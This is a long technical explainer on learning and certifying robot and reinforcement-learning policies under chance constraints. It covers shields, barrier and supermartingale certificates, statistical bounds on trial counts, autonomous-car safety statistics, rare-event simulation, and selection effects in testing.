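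The robot can follow the second policy only if it keeps count of its scrapes. If it knows only which junction it has reached, it has to act the same way there whether or not it has been scraped. With a limit of 1%, the best deterministic policy based only on the junction takes two of the three shortcuts and saves two minutes.

Adding the remaining budget to the state makes the backward calculation possible again. Let q(b, k) be the failure probability when the robot can afford b more scrapes and has k junctions left. If it always takes the shortcut, then

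q(b, k) = 0.1 × q(b − 1, k − 1) + 0.9 × q(b, k − 1),

where q is 1 once b is negative, and 0 if the robot gets past the last junction with b at zero or above. Working backwards gives q(0, 2) = 0.19 and q(1, 2) = 0.01, so q(1, 3) = 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028, as before.

The disadvantage is that there are many more states. In the experiments of *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, a robot moves on a grid of 2,500 positions. Adding 225 levels of accumulated cost increases the number of states to 562,500.

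### One certificate for every policy

The recursion needs the transition probabilities, which a learner has to estimate. Lu and Yi handle the estimation error with a "Bellman distributional certificate", a table of upper bounds on the failure probability for every state, remaining budget and time step. (The name comes from Richard Bellman, who developed this kind of backward calculation.)

The runs never end, and the cost at step t counts with weight γᵗ for some γ below 1. The certificate needs a finite table, so it ignores costs after some step and subtracts the most they could add from the budget. If γ is 0.9 and no step costs more than 1, everything after step 70 adds less than 0.01. The certificate also measures costs in whole units, rounding the budget down and every cost up, so any run that stays within the rounded budget also stays within the real one. The unit has to be small, because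 even with a unit of 0.01, rounding could add as much as 0.7 to the total cost over 70 steps. A policy whose total cost often ends just under the budget may fail the rounded test even when the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly.

To estimate those probabilities, the learner tries every action in every state n times. For each state-action pair it then keeps all the distributions p that are close enough to the observed frequencies p̂, meaning that

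KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ [(m − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(SA/δ)] / n.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and m is the largest number of next states any action can lead to. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true distribution is in its set. At each step of the recursion, the certificate uses the distribution in the set that makes failure most likely.

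Suppose 1,000 tries of the robot's shortcut produced 100 scrapes. If we treat the shortcut as a single state-action pair and set δ at 5%, the set includes scrape probabilities up to 14.7%. The certificate for always taking the shortcut is then 5.9%, while the true failure probability is 2.8%. With 100,000 tries and the same scrape rate, the certificate falls to 3.1%. The policy that stops after its first scrape has a certificate of zero however much data there is, because it can't fail at any scrape probability.

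The same sets work for every policy because Lu and Yi's δ covers errors in the estimated transition probabilities. If all the sets contain the true probabilities, every policy's certificate is valid, even if the policy was chosen after looking at the data. A learner that instead estimated a failure rate for each policy would have to allow for the chance that some bad ones look good by luck, and with 100 states and two actions there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

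Lu and Yi prove that the number of samples needed is at most proportional to

m × S × A × [1/((1 − γ)³g²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

apart from logarithmic factors. With that many samples, the algorithm returns a policy that respects the limit ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its expected reward is within g of the best policy whose rounded failure probability is at most ε − ρ, plus any shortfall left by the planner. The first term is the cost of estimating rewards, and the second is the cost of certifying policies close to the limit. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on S, A, γ, g and ρ, so in the worst case no learner with the same access to data can do much better. The closest earlier result needed a number of samples that grew with the square of the number of states.

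These numbers are still large when the limit ε is small. A failure probability can't be negative, so the margin ρ can't exceed ε. With ε = 1% and γ = 0.99, the second term is at least one million for each state-action pair, not counting constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the learner must be given an upper limit on how many next states each action can lead to. The learner must be able to try any action from any state any number of times, which is usually possible only in a simulator. The theorem also assumes a planning "oracle", a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among those with acceptable certificates. It therefore limits how much data the learner needs but not how long the planning takes, and Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy exactly is NP-hard.

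The main experiment controls a battery in a simulated electricity network with 14 connection points. The policy is allowed to exceed a limit on accumulated overload in up to 15% of runs. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy in all 60. A baseline that limited average overload, using Markov's inequality, returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. But the best policy's return was only 0.2% higher than the most the baseline could achieve with perfect knowledge, so in this problem the chance constraint's main benefit was needing fewer samples. A limit of 15% is far looser than most safety requirements.

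### Training towards the limit

In their review of earlier work, Lu and Yi conclude that algorithms for learning under a chance constraint typically offer no finite-sample guarantee on the original failure probability of a policy chosen from data. Instead, these algorithms optimise a substitute for the constraint or are proved to converge eventually, so they train the policy towards the limit without certifying that it meets the limit.

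*Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses Cantelli's inequality as the substitute. The value at risk is the cost that a run exceeds with probability ε, so limiting it to the budget d is the same as the chance constraint. By Cantelli's inequality, the policy meets this limit if its mean total cost is at least √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations below d.

The variance depends on the square of the total cost, which can't be written as a sum of per-step terms in the original state. Tangri and Calliess therefore add the cost so far, y, to the state. Without discounting, the squared total is the sum of c² + 2yc over all steps, where c is the step's cost, so the usual learning algorithms can estimate its average.

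The main advantage is that the algorithm can learn about risk without failing, because it estimates the mean and variance from ordinary runs. An algorithm that counts failures gets no information about risk until one occurs. The method also limits how much each update changes the policy, and the paper bounds how far a single update can push the policy past the substitute constraint. The method can't certify a small failure probability, because that bound contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 when γ is 0.99, and because the algorithm doesn't allow for sampling error in its estimates of the mean and variance.

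One of the test environments is a four-by-four grid of snow and ice. A snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus 10 if the agent slips, which happens with probability 0.1, so ice has the lower average cost, at 1.5 per tile. The limit allows a total above 15 in at most 5% of runs. A route of six snow tiles always costs 12. A route of six ice tiles costs 9 on average but exceeds 15 if the agent slips at least twice, which happens in 11.4% of runs. Two baselines, one with no safety constraint and one that limited the average cost, chose the ice. A third limited conditional value at risk and met the constraint on average, but still had violations. Only Tangri and Calliess's method switched entirely to snow.

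In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot could run out of battery on at most 10% of runs. With a large battery, the method had no failures during training. This result covers only five training runs, and it also reflects how conservative Cantelli's inequality is. At ε = 10%, the inequality requires the mean energy use to be three standard deviations below the battery's capacity, while 1.28 would be enough for a normal distribution.

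Lu and Yi also have a method that learns directly from trajectories, without estimating transition probabilities. Training tries to meet the limit but doesn't guarantee it, so a separate test on fresh trajectories decides whether to accept the finished policy. If the policy doesn't pass, the algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved.

### Deliberate failures and coin tosses

A policy that meets a chance constraint exactly can keep taking risks after it has failed. With a limit of 1%, the delivery robot's best deterministic policy takes the second shortcut even if the robot was scraped on the first. If the robot is scraped again, the run has already failed, so the policy takes the third shortcut too. This policy saves 2.82 minutes on average, but a small part of that saving comes from runs that have already failed.

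The incentive is stronger when a failed run adds little to the objective being minimized, as it did for the standard controllers in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. Allowing more failures didn't lower the objective for successful runs, and the robot just abandoned more deliveries.

The paper's alternative leaves unsafe runs out of the objective. That alone would create a new incentive to crash during high-cost runs, because doing so would lower the average cost. The objective therefore also ignores safe runs above a certain cost, and those runs no longer count towards the required safety level. The robot then takes risks only where they help it finish. In an environment with a narrow gap between obstacles, the average cost of safe runs fell from 16.23 to 14.31.

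The paper proves that dividing the space into a grid reduces the controller's safety by at most an amount proportional to the cell width, if the transition probabilities are known and vary smoothly. With the noise and grid used in the experiments, however, this bound is far greater than 1, so only the simulations support the reported safety levels. A version trained with neural networks has no such bound. It adjusts the penalty for failure until about the right fraction of 1,000 simulated runs succeed, so it too is trained towards the limit.

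Randomising can also help. If the delivery robot's limit is 0.5%, a deterministic policy can meet it only by never failing, because any that can fail does so with probability at least 0.9%. The best policy that never fails stops at the first scrape and saves 2.71 minutes. If a robot scraped at the first junction instead tossed a coin to decide whether to follow the riskier policy, it would fail on 0.5% of runs and save 2.765 minutes on average.

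Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that, under continuity assumptions, a policy can achieve the best reward within the safety limit by tossing a weighted coin between two actions in each state. Each action can be plotted as a point by its probability of staying safe and its expected reward. Mixing two actions gives the points on the line between them, and the best reward for a given safety level always lies on such a line or at a single action's point. When ε, the allowed probability of a violation, is zero, a deterministic policy is enough.

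In practice, Shen and colleagues use an existing algorithm to train policies at several risk levels, then choose two of them and the probability of using each. That algorithm limits a discounted count of unsafe steps, so this method also only trains towards the chance constraint. Mixing whole policies can also expose some runs to more risk than the limit allows. If half of the runs use a policy that fails 2% of the time and the rest use one that never fails, the overall failure rate meets a 1% limit, but anyone who depends on a particular run may face a 2% risk.

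### Filtering actions while the policy runs

A run-time filter checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces the action if it is too risky. The guarantee then applies to any policy behind the filter, including a neural network that no one can verify, but it depends on the filter's model of the environment.

A barrier function h is a score that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to a wall. Mestres and colleagues call it a probabilistic control barrier function if every safe state has a command for which

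P(h(next state) ≥ αh(current state)) ≥ 1 − p,

where p is the failure limit for one step and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, a robot one metre from the wall must still be at least 0.9 metres away at the next step, except with probability p. A larger α makes the robot approach the wall more slowly.

The condition holds in every safe state, whatever happened earlier in the run, so the probabilities multiply. The robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − p)ᴴ. For a small total risk, this is almost the same bound as splitting the risk equally across the steps with Boole's inequality. The bound requires each step's disturbance to be an independent draw from the same distribution, and the number of steps to be finite. Mestres and colleagues point out that if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the system will eventually leave the safe set under any controller.

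A different kind of filter limits the risk over the whole run. It uses a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and never rises on average from one step to the next. If V starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. This is because, if each run is stopped when it first becomes unsafe, the average of V across runs stays at or below 0.01, while V is at least 1 in every failed run. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale, so V is called a supermartingale certificate. The filter blocks any action that would raise V on average.

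For example, suppose a robot starts 12 steps from a wall, with open space behind it. Each move takes it one step away from the wall with probability 0.6 and one step closer with probability 0.4. The function V = (2/3)ᵏ, where k is the number of steps to the wall, stays constant on average. It equals 1 at the wall and 0.0077 at the start, so the robot hits the wall with probability at most 0.77%, however long it runs.

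This result is sensitive to the model. If the robot actually moves closer with probability 0.45, the chance that it ever hits the wall is 9%. If the two moves are equally likely, it is certain to hit the wall eventually. The condition must also hold in every state the robot can reach before failing. If V is a trained neural network, checking a sample of states can't prove that it does.

Small average increases in V weaken the guarantee less over a limited time. If V can rise by up to 0.00001 per step on average, the bound for 1,000 steps increases from 1% to 2%. Designers need this finite-time version when disturbances are unbounded and the robot has limited room, because no function starting below 1 could then meet the original conditions. Mestres and colleagues note that martingale methods use only the average effect of a disturbance, so they are conservative when the designer knows more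 about its distribution.

### Shields

A shield is a filter for Markov decision processes that blocks actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. It calculates this likelihood from the transition probabilities, assuming the safest possible behaviour after the action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on a slippery path beside lava. Its software calculates the risk of every state-action pair once, before training. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, agents learned the task with only a few falls into the lava. An agent without a shield also learned to reach the goal, but it kept falling in throughout training.

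These thresholds apply to one action at a time. Suppose a shield allows any action that adds at most one percentage point of risk compared with the safest option. A policy that takes 50 such actions in a row can fail with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common probabilistic shields don't guarantee any limit on the total failure probability for this reason.

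They also prove that no shield can keep every policy within the limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose half of all runs start in fog and half in clear weather. In either, a reckless action always causes a crash and a careful one never does. If the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%, a policy that is reckless in only one kind of weather meets it. But during a foggy run, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in clear weather. If it allows the reckless action in both kinds of weather, a policy that is always reckless will crash every time. If it blocks the action in either kind, it needlessly interferes with a policy that is reckless only in that weather.

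Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything that could have happened differently, and in their experiments it blocked the same actions as a shield that permits no extra risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best and adds up the risks taken so far, requiring the safest actions once the total exceeds the limit. It blocks few actions but has a weaker guarantee. A third shield divides the permitted risk between situations in advance, for example by allowing reckless actions in fog but never in clear weather. It guarantees the limit and allows many more actions than the pessimistic shield, but it may have to store many histories.

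*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a shield that accepts every safe policy and no unsafe ones, where "safe" means safe under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. This appears to contradict the impossibility result, but both can hold if, for example, the policy has to specify how it divides its permitted risk among the possible next states. The shield in the foggy run would then have access to the amount of risk the policy had reserved for clear weather.

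### Building a shield from recorded data

Most shields require the designer to know the transition probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) instead builds a shield from a fixed set of recorded runs, for situations where experimenting would be too dangerous or expensive. The method estimates the probability of each transition and uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each estimate. If a state-action pair occurs N times in the data, the interval extends √(ln(2/δ′)/(2N)) on either side of the estimate, where δ′ is δ divided by the number of transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values.

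The shield then uses the worst-case probabilities within the intervals to calculate each action's chance of reaching a target before any unsafe state, and it blocks actions whose chance is too low. Using only the remaining actions, the learner improves on the policy that produced the data, but it keeps that policy's behaviour where data are scarce. Across four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and usually improved average and worst-case performance, especially when there was little data.

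The shield guarantees only that an acceptable way to continue exists after each action. It does not limit the policy's total failure probability, because Galesloot and colleagues ignore risks taken earlier in a run to keep the calculation manageable. A policy can still take many small risks that add up, as Heck and colleagues describe. The designer must also know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. If a door can jam but the model leaves this out, the shield will treat jamming as impossible however much data it has.

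The intervals are also wide for rare events. Suppose there are 1,000 state-action pairs with two possible next states each, and δ is 5%. After 100 visits to a pair, the interval extends 24 percentage points either side of the estimate. Narrowing this to one point takes about 56,000 visits to every pair, and a fixed dataset may contain very few visits to actions the old policy avoided. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and mention that tighter intervals are possible. The sets Lu and Yi use need only about 1,730 tries without an outcome to bound its probability at 1%.

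## How many trials certify a small failure probability?

A user who doesn't trust a shield's model of the world can run the finished policy many times and count the failures. The simplest calculations assume that the policy is fixed and wasn't chosen as the best-looking of many candidates, and that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as later operation.

### Passing without a failure

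By the same reasoning as in the scenario approach, a policy with failure probability p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ if p is above ε. A tester who approves the policy only after n failure-free trials therefore keeps the certification error within δ if

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

With δ at 5%, certifying ε = 1% takes 299 trials, ε = 0.1% takes 2,995, and ε = one in a million takes about 3.0 million. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of trials is about 3/ε.

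The test often rejects good policies. A robot that fails on 0.5% of trips meets the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trips without a failure. Even a robot that fails on 0.1% of trips is rejected about a quarter of the time.

A test that tolerates some failures is fairer to good policies but takes longer. Clopper and Pearson published the exact bound for this case in 1934. If the tester sees k failures in n trials, the upper bound on the failure probability is the value of p that solves

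Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures. For any p above the bound, this probability is below δ. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. Certifying ε = 1% takes 473 trials with one failure and 628 with two. The robot that fails on 0.1% of trips has a 92% chance of passing the 473-trial test.

Many researchers report two-sided intervals, which use half of δ for each end. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot systems, gives 83.2% as the lower limit on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. The one-sided limit at the same δ is 86.1%.

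### Bounds for scores as well as failures

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent outcomes between 0 and 1, including partial scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at most

observed average + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0, the expected value is the failure probability. Certifying ε = 1% then takes 14,979 failure-free trials, 50 times as many as the exact rule. Certifying ε = 0.1% takes about 1.5 million.

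Hoeffding's bound is loose for small failure probabilities because its margin has to cover the most variable outcomes possible. A pass-or-fail outcome with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a policy that fails half the time and 0.0099 for one that fails on 1% of trials. Hoeffding's margin is the same for both, so the number of trials needed to certify a failure probability of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

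Empirical Bernstein bounds use the variance of the data instead of the worst possible variance. In a version that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, the margin is

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. After a run of successes V is zero, but the second term remains, because the sample may have missed a rare failure. Certifying ε = 1% takes 862 failure-free trials.

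Student's t bound has a smaller margin, equal to the sample standard deviation divided by √n, times a factor that is about 1.65 in large samples. The bound is exact for normally distributed scores and often close for averages of many similar scores. It can be useless for rare failures. After two successful trials, for example, the sample standard deviation is zero, so the bound certifies a failure probability of zero.

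Betting gives another kind of bound. The tester starts with one dollar and bets before each trial that the policy will succeed. On a stake of s dollars, the tester wins sε/(1 − ε) dollars if the policy succeeds and loses the stake if it fails. The tester breaks even on average if the failure probability is exactly ε and loses money on average if it is higher. In both cases the tester's wealth is a supermartingale, like the safety certificates used in run-time filters, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. A tester who turns one dollar into 20 can therefore reject, with δ = 5%, the hypothesis that the failure probability is ε or more.

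If the tester bets all their wealth on each trial, every success multiplies it by 1/(1 − ε). The wealth reaches 20 dollars after 299 successes, the same number the zero-failure rule requires, but a single failure leaves the tester with nothing. With smaller bets, the wealth grows more slowly but survives failures. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) developed the idea for scores between 0 and 1.

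The bounds differ more when the tester records scores. Suppose a robot damages 10% of its cargo on one trip in five and none on the others, for an average of 2%, and the user allows an average of 3%. The last column of the table shows how many trips each bound needs if the data match these proportions. The betting figure assumes the tester places the largest safe stake.

| Bound | Assumption about independent outcomes | Failure-free trials for ε = 1% | Trips for the cargo limit |
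|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | Pass or fail | 299 | Not applicable |
| Hoeffding | Between 0 and 1 | 14,979 | 14,979 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Between 0 and 1 | 862 | 1,245 |
| Betting | Between 0 and 1 | 299 | About 320 |
| Student's t | Normally distributed | 2 (invalid) | About 46 |

The t bound needs the fewest trips because it assumes the data contain enough information about rare, severe damage. The betting bound still allows for a trip that destroys the whole cargo, even though none has happened yet.

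### Stopping when the results look good

The Clopper–Pearson bound requires the tester to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a company plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 trials because one failure in 473 would also pass. A robot that fails on just over 1% of trips has a 5.0% chance of passing the first test, and the extension raises this to 7.6%. Allowing a further extension to 628 trials with two failures raises it to 9.3%. With unlimited extensions, a robot only slightly over the limit is almost certain to pass eventually, because its observed failure rate will at some point be low enough by chance.

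A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every trial, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of the intervals contain the true value, so the tester can look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) notes that each interval, taken alone, is also an ordinary confidence interval. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) describes confidence sequences as generalising fixed-sample bounds such as Hoeffding's.

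The betting method produces a confidence sequence directly, because the limit on the tester's wealth holds at all times simultaneously. The tester runs a separate bet against each possible failure probability and rules out those whose bets have reached 1/δ dollars. If the stake is always 80% of the current wealth, ruling out failure probabilities of 1% or more takes 373 trials with no failure, 574 with one and 775 with two. The fixed tests need 299, 473 and 628. The betting method needs more trials, but it lets the tester continue after a failure without deciding beforehand how long to go on.

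### What robot trials can certify

Few tests of learned robot policies on hardware are large enough to certify a 1% limit. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that practical constraints often limit evaluations of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials. With δ at 5%, 10 trials without a failure certify a failure probability of at most 25.9%, and 60 certify one of at most 4.9%.

Recent evaluations leave wide uncertainty about failure rates. *HAF-VLA* (2026), on humanoid robot control, reports ten real runs for each method and task. One success in ten gives a 95% interval of 2% to 40% for the success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) also uses ten trials for each method and task, so even ten successes are consistent with a failure probability of up to 28%. That figure comes from the Wilson interval, an approximation that many robotics researchers use. The exact two-sided limit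 is 31%.

Larger evaluations narrow the interval. In *HWAM* (2026), a humanoid robot picked up candy successfully in 84 of 119 trials, giving an interval of 61.9% to 78.0% for its success rate. This interval describes only that trained policy, because it does not cover variation between training runs. *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026) uses 300 runs for each condition, just enough to certify a failure probability of at most 1% if none of them fails.

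At these failure rates, researchers mostly want to know which of two policies is better. Even this comparison is difficult with few trials. *Physical AI* warns that a difference between 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, quotes Kress-Gazit and colleagues' warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

Better test designs save some trials. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that needs up to 32% fewer trials without losing accuracy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports saving about 45% by scoring how far the robot gets with a task instead of recording only success or failure. In one case, 18 scored trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. Pairing real trials with simulated ones saves up to a quarter when their results are highly correlated, and nothing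 when they are unrelated. These savings apply to comparisons and estimates of average performance, and a robot's average progress on a task doesn't show how often it hits someone.

The number of trials can also overstate the evidence. Robot trials may share an operator or a physical set-up, as *Physical AI* points out, and then they are not independent. For claims about new objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose a robot picks up each of 30 new objects ten times without a failure. If it always succeeds or always fails on a given object, the 300 successes amount to only 30 independent trials. They certify that the robot fails on at most 9.5% of such objects, whereas 300 independent trials would certify at most 1%.

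### When failures are very rare

A common target for catastrophic failures in aircraft systems is one per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this with δ = 5% takes about 3.0 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years with one system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't establish such low failure rates for software. They also rejected reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as developers fix faults, because they also need too much testing.

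Another proposal is to run several separately written programs and let them outvote a faulty one. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, simultaneous failures would be extremely rare. But different programmers can make the same mistakes, and confirming that joint failures are rare enough would again take an impractical amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. If an assessor starts with no strong opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees the system run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half. A year of perfect operation therefore gives little confidence that the system will run for the next thousand years without failing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability that assessors can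 justify scientifically "relatively modest".

Road deaths are another very rare failure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

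Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

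Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), it adds about 50 million each quarter, so it would have passed 275 million in July. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell and was killed by another vehicle. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and any others would raise it further.

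Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It has better evidence on serious injuries, which are more common. The published figures imply three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. If the human rate is treated as known, the exact 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 13% of the human rate.

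RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, which would take Waymo about 55 years at its current pace. A larger improvement is much easier to demonstrate. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allows at most two deaths in 578 million miles. Waymo now drives that far in about three years. But passengers and other road users would bear the risk while the company collected the evidence.

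Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, so it doesn't test a fixed policy. The company says that splitting the data by version would weaken the statistics, and it uses a separate safety assessment to decide whether to release new software. The miles come from a limited range of conditions as well. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

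### Rare-event simulation

An engineer can estimate a small failure probability with fewer simulated runs by making failures more common and correcting for the change. In importance sampling, the engineer draws disturbances from a distribution q that makes failures more likely than the original distribution p does. Each failure is weighted by its likelihood ratio, p(x)/q(x), where x is the disturbance, and each success counts as zero. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under p.

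The robot that passes a wall with a margin of 0.48 m and a normally distributed position error of standard deviation 0.1 m hits the wall about once in a million runs. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 100 million ordinary simulations. If the engineer instead draws errors with a mean of 0.48 m towards the wall, half of the simulated runs fail. Each failure gets a very small weight to correct for this shift, and about 540 runs give the same accuracy.

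A second method, splitting, reaches rare failures in stages. The engineer might run 1,000 simulations, keep the 10% that come closest to failing, and restart copies of them from their most dangerous points with fresh randomness. After six stages, totaling about 6,000 runs, a one-in-a-million failure is common enough to observe. Splitting works well only if the engineer can measure how close a run is to failure. A sudden sensor fault, for example, may give no warning at any earlier stage.

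Both methods need fewer runs because they assume that the simulator has the correct probabilities, including those of extreme disturbances. If the robot's real standard deviation is 0.12 m, it hits the wall about 32 times in a million runs, and running more simulations at 0.1 m will never reveal the error. Importance sampling can also miss a type of failure. If there is an equally distant wall on the robot's other side, pushing the simulated errors towards the first wall leaves practically no runs that hit the second, so the estimate is half the true probability, with no sign of the error in the results.

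### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can combine test results with other evidence that a policy is safe, such as design reviews or the record of an earlier version. That evidence is expressed as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which is then updated with the test results. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) evaluates robot policies with a uniform prior, under which every failure rate is equally plausible before testing. With that prior, 298 failure-free trials give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, one trial fewer than the zero-failure rule requires.

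A more favourable prior would reduce the number of trials needed, but assessors can rarely justify a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before testing, that a robot's failure probability is at most 0.01%, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1%. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.01% and the other 10% just above 1%, where an unacceptable robot is most likely to pass. After n trials without a failure, the odds that the robot meets the 1% limit are

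9 × (0.9999/0.99)ⁿ to 1.

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after 76 trials. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 296 trials, and one who starts with 10% needs 517. For road deaths, starting with 90% confidence that a car's rate is at most a tenth of the human rate would reduce the failure-free miles needed from 275 million to about 76 million.

The assessor's stated belief must be about a failure rate well below the limit. If the only stated belief is 90% confidence that the robot meets the 1% limit, the least favourable prior puts acceptable and unacceptable robots just on either side of 1%. Both kinds pass trials almost equally often, so no number of successful trials raises the confidence above 90%.

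The 95% in this result is a degree of belief and does not mean that δ is 5%. A robot that fails on just over 1% of trips has a 47% chance of passing 76 trials. The method is conservative about everything the assessor left unstated, but it does not correct the original 90%. An assessor who is too confident in design reviews will approve unsafe robots far more often than the 95% would imply.

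## How can a policy be chosen from data and still be tested fairly?

The trial counts in the last section hold if the developer fixed the policy before testing. Most developers train many policies, with different settings or random starting points, and keep the one with the best results. That policy may have done best because it is safe or because it was lucky, and luck matters more as the number of policies grows.

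### How selection raises the error

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of its delivery robot, and every version fails on just over 1% of trips. The company tests each version on 299 fresh trips and approves any that completes them without a failure. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the probability that the company approves at least one unsafe robot is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even though each test had a δ of 5%.

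A robot that fails more often is less likely to pass the test by luck, but a large enough search can still find one that does. A version that fails on 3% of trips has about one chance in 9,000 of completing 299 trips without a failure, so testing 20 such versions would almost never lead to an approval. If 10,000 were tested, the chance that at least one would be approved is 67%. Training can easily involve a search of that size, since every adjustment of the weights makes a new policy.

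The same problem arises if an optimiser computes a valid upper bound on the risk of every policy and then selects the highest-scoring one among those that look safe. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that the probability of choosing an unsafe policy can then be as large as δ times the number of policies, up to 100%. Lu and Yi's certificates avoid this because they are valid for all policies at once.

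### Splitting the data or dividing the error

The simplest remedy is to split the data before training. The developer uses one part to train policies and choose one, then tests only that policy on the other part. The error stays at δ however many policies the developer compared, because only one is tested and the test data had no influence on the choice. The disadvantage is that the developer can't use the test data to improve the policy.

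A developer who wants to test several policies can instead divide δ among them with the Bonferroni correction, which allows each of N tests a certification error of δ/N. By Boole's inequality, the probability that any unsafe policy passes is then at most δ, even if the tests share data. For the 20 robots, each test is allowed an error of 0.25% and needs 597 failure-free trips instead of 299. The number of trips per version grows only with the logarithm of N, but the company has to run them for every version. With 1,000 versions, each would need 986 trips.

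Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the policies. The developer puts the policies in order, usually starting with the one most likely to be safe, and tests each with the full δ. Testing stops at the first policy that doesn't pass. The procedure can approve an unsafe policy only if it approves the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The developer must choose the order without looking at the test data. If the order is poor, testing may stop before reaching any good policies, but the δ bound still holds.

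### Learn then Test

These corrections are especially useful when one set of records can test many settings of the same system. Suppose a warehouse robot has a network that estimates its chance of picking up each item without dropping it. The robot attempts an item only if the estimate is above a threshold, and leaves the rest for a person. The company wants the robot to drop at most 2% of all items. The company has the robot attempt 1,000 randomly chosen items with no threshold, and records the results. It can then count how many of the drops each threshold would have allowed.

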